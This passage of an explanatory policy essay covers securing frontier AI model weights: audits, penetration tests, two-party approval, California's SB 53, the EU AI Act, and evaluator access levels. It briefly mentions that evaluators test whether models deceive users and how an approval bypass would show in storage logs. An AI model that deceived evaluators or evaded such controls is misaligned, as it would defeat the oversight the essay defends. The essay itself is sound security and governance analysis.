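A physical test would be the best evidence. Anthropic and a provider could load a server with a worthless model the same size as the real one, then give a skilled team a few weeks and the help of a data-centre manager to try to extract it without setting off an alarm. It would also help to know whether Anthropic receives access logs that the provider can't alter, and how many of the provider's employees can approve a change to the machines. An outside auditor could confirm all this without publishing anything useful to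 a thief.

The question of a breach is now largely historical, because the 2026 policy no longer contains the list of attackers Habryka relied on. For models like those covered by ASL-3, Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong case that theft won't make individuals or small teams much more dangerous. For models that could automate research, the policy adds that companies bound by a credible safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might then fall outside the requirement. The change makes the policy more consistent but adds no protection against a provider that breaks the rules.

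### Auditors and outside testers

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to that officer. At least 200 employees receive complete copies of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers its models pose and the measures to reduce them. If a report claimed that no one could access the weights alone, some of those readers would probably know whether it was true. Disputing the claim would mean criticising their employer, so Anthropic's promised protection against retaliation matters a good deal.

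About once a year, Anthropic has an outside firm review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't cover substantive outcomes, so the firm could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time even if the security measures it described worked badly.

Anthropic also promises a full outside review of a Risk Report when its model meets the company's definition of being able to automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out too much for readers to judge it. A trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish their disagreements. These are good rules, but Anthropic selects reviewers for their experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, and experts in that may not know how to test an approval system.

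Security auditors are better suited to the job, and Anthropic uses them too. It holds certifications such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type 2, in which an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. These mainly show that a company runs an orderly security programme, and they don't measure how hard it would be to steal a model. Outside auditors also examined the first design of the ASL-3 controls, and Anthropic says they suggested important improvements. This is slight evidence that outside review finds problems, although the company hasn't said what the problems were.

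The most direct test comes from penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems. Anthropic says it regularly hires them to look for weaknesses that could expose the weights. But the company that hires the testers usually decides what they may attack and can keep the results private. A statement that testers with an ordinary employee's laptop failed to reach the weights in a month would be much more informative than a statement that tests took place.

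An auditor can check two-party control with fairly little work, for example by taking a random sample of the occasions when someone opened the weights and looking for the matching approvals. If 5% of all such occasions had no second approver, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The sample should come from the storage system's own log, because anyone who bypassed the approval system would leave no trace in its records. The auditor should also try to open a decoy model using only one account.

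### What the law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering. Developers may choose their own methods, and the law doesn't require two approvers or an independent audit. Its main effect is therefore to make companies publish their practices and follow them.

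The same law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it counts the theft of weights as one only if the theft results in death or injury. By the time anyone could show that, the thief might have had the model for years. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a definition that would include any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights. This would be an improvement, because the authorities could warn other developers while the method of attack was still new. However, Anthropic is one of the companies that the rule would govern.

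Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for systemic risks and to protect the models and the machines they run on. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on how to meet these requirements. Companies that sign the code commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). Where appropriate, that access includes a model's internal components and versions without safeguards.

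GovAI notes that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's law built on company frameworks such as Anthropic's. Regulators had little else to start from, but this means the companies helped set the standard by which others will judge them. A control that no company had published is also less likely to appear in a law.

### Outside evaluators need access too

Evaluators test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards hold. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. To do this well, evaluators may need deeper access than customers have, and each person who gets it adds another account that a thief could use.

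Hurel and colleagues work at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security research body. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with support from Google, which has an interest in how much access developers must give. They use three levels of access:

- At the first level, known as black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers.
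- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each word, and may let evaluators fine-tune the model.
- White-box access includes the weights, the training data and detailed documents about how the developer built the model.

Black-box access creates the least risk of theft but limits what evaluators can learn. They can ask only a limited number of questions, and their choice of questions may bias the result. They may also misjudge why a model gave an answer. A model that refuses to discuss a virus might lack the knowledge, or it might have the knowledge but refuse because of a safeguard that somebody could remove. Looking inside the model can help evaluators determine which is the case.

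Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk that come with giving evaluators access, including model theft, stolen credentials, accidental exposure, and access that continues after the evaluation ends.

If 20 employees can copy the weights and each has a 1% chance of causing a theft in a year, adding ten evaluators with the same access and risk raises the chance of at least one theft from about 18% to 26%. These figures are illustrative, and evaluators might be safer or riskier than staff. A small research group may have less secure laptops than the developer, and probably has fewer people watching for intruders.

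But the calculation assumes that evaluators can copy the weights, and they rarely need to. They can use the same restricted interfaces as the developer's researchers, or an isolated room if an experiment needs the raw weights. Their access should expire when the evaluation ends.

Evaluators may object that a developer who controls the room can also watch what they test, or tune the model to pass. A written agreement could let the security team monitor how much data leaves without reading the evaluators' questions. This would separate protecting the weights from controlling the findings, but it won't satisfy everyone because the developer still owns the machines.

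Hurel and colleagues found no agreement on how much access is enough. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and earlier research found that some companies were open with evaluators while others gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. A developer can cite security as a reason to refuse, and outsiders can't easily tell a real concern from an excuse. The concern is probably real if the company refuses to hand over weights but offers a safer way to do the same work, such as supervised access on its own servers.

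Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access, including who pays the evaluators and how they stay independent. An evaluator who depends on one developer for income has a reason not to upset it.

Checking the security of a model's weights requires much less access than testing the model. To find out whether two people must approve an export, an auditor needs the approval rules, the logs and permission to try exporting a decoy file without the required approval, but doesn't need to read the weights. A developer that worries about letting more people near its models could therefore still let outsiders check how it protects them.
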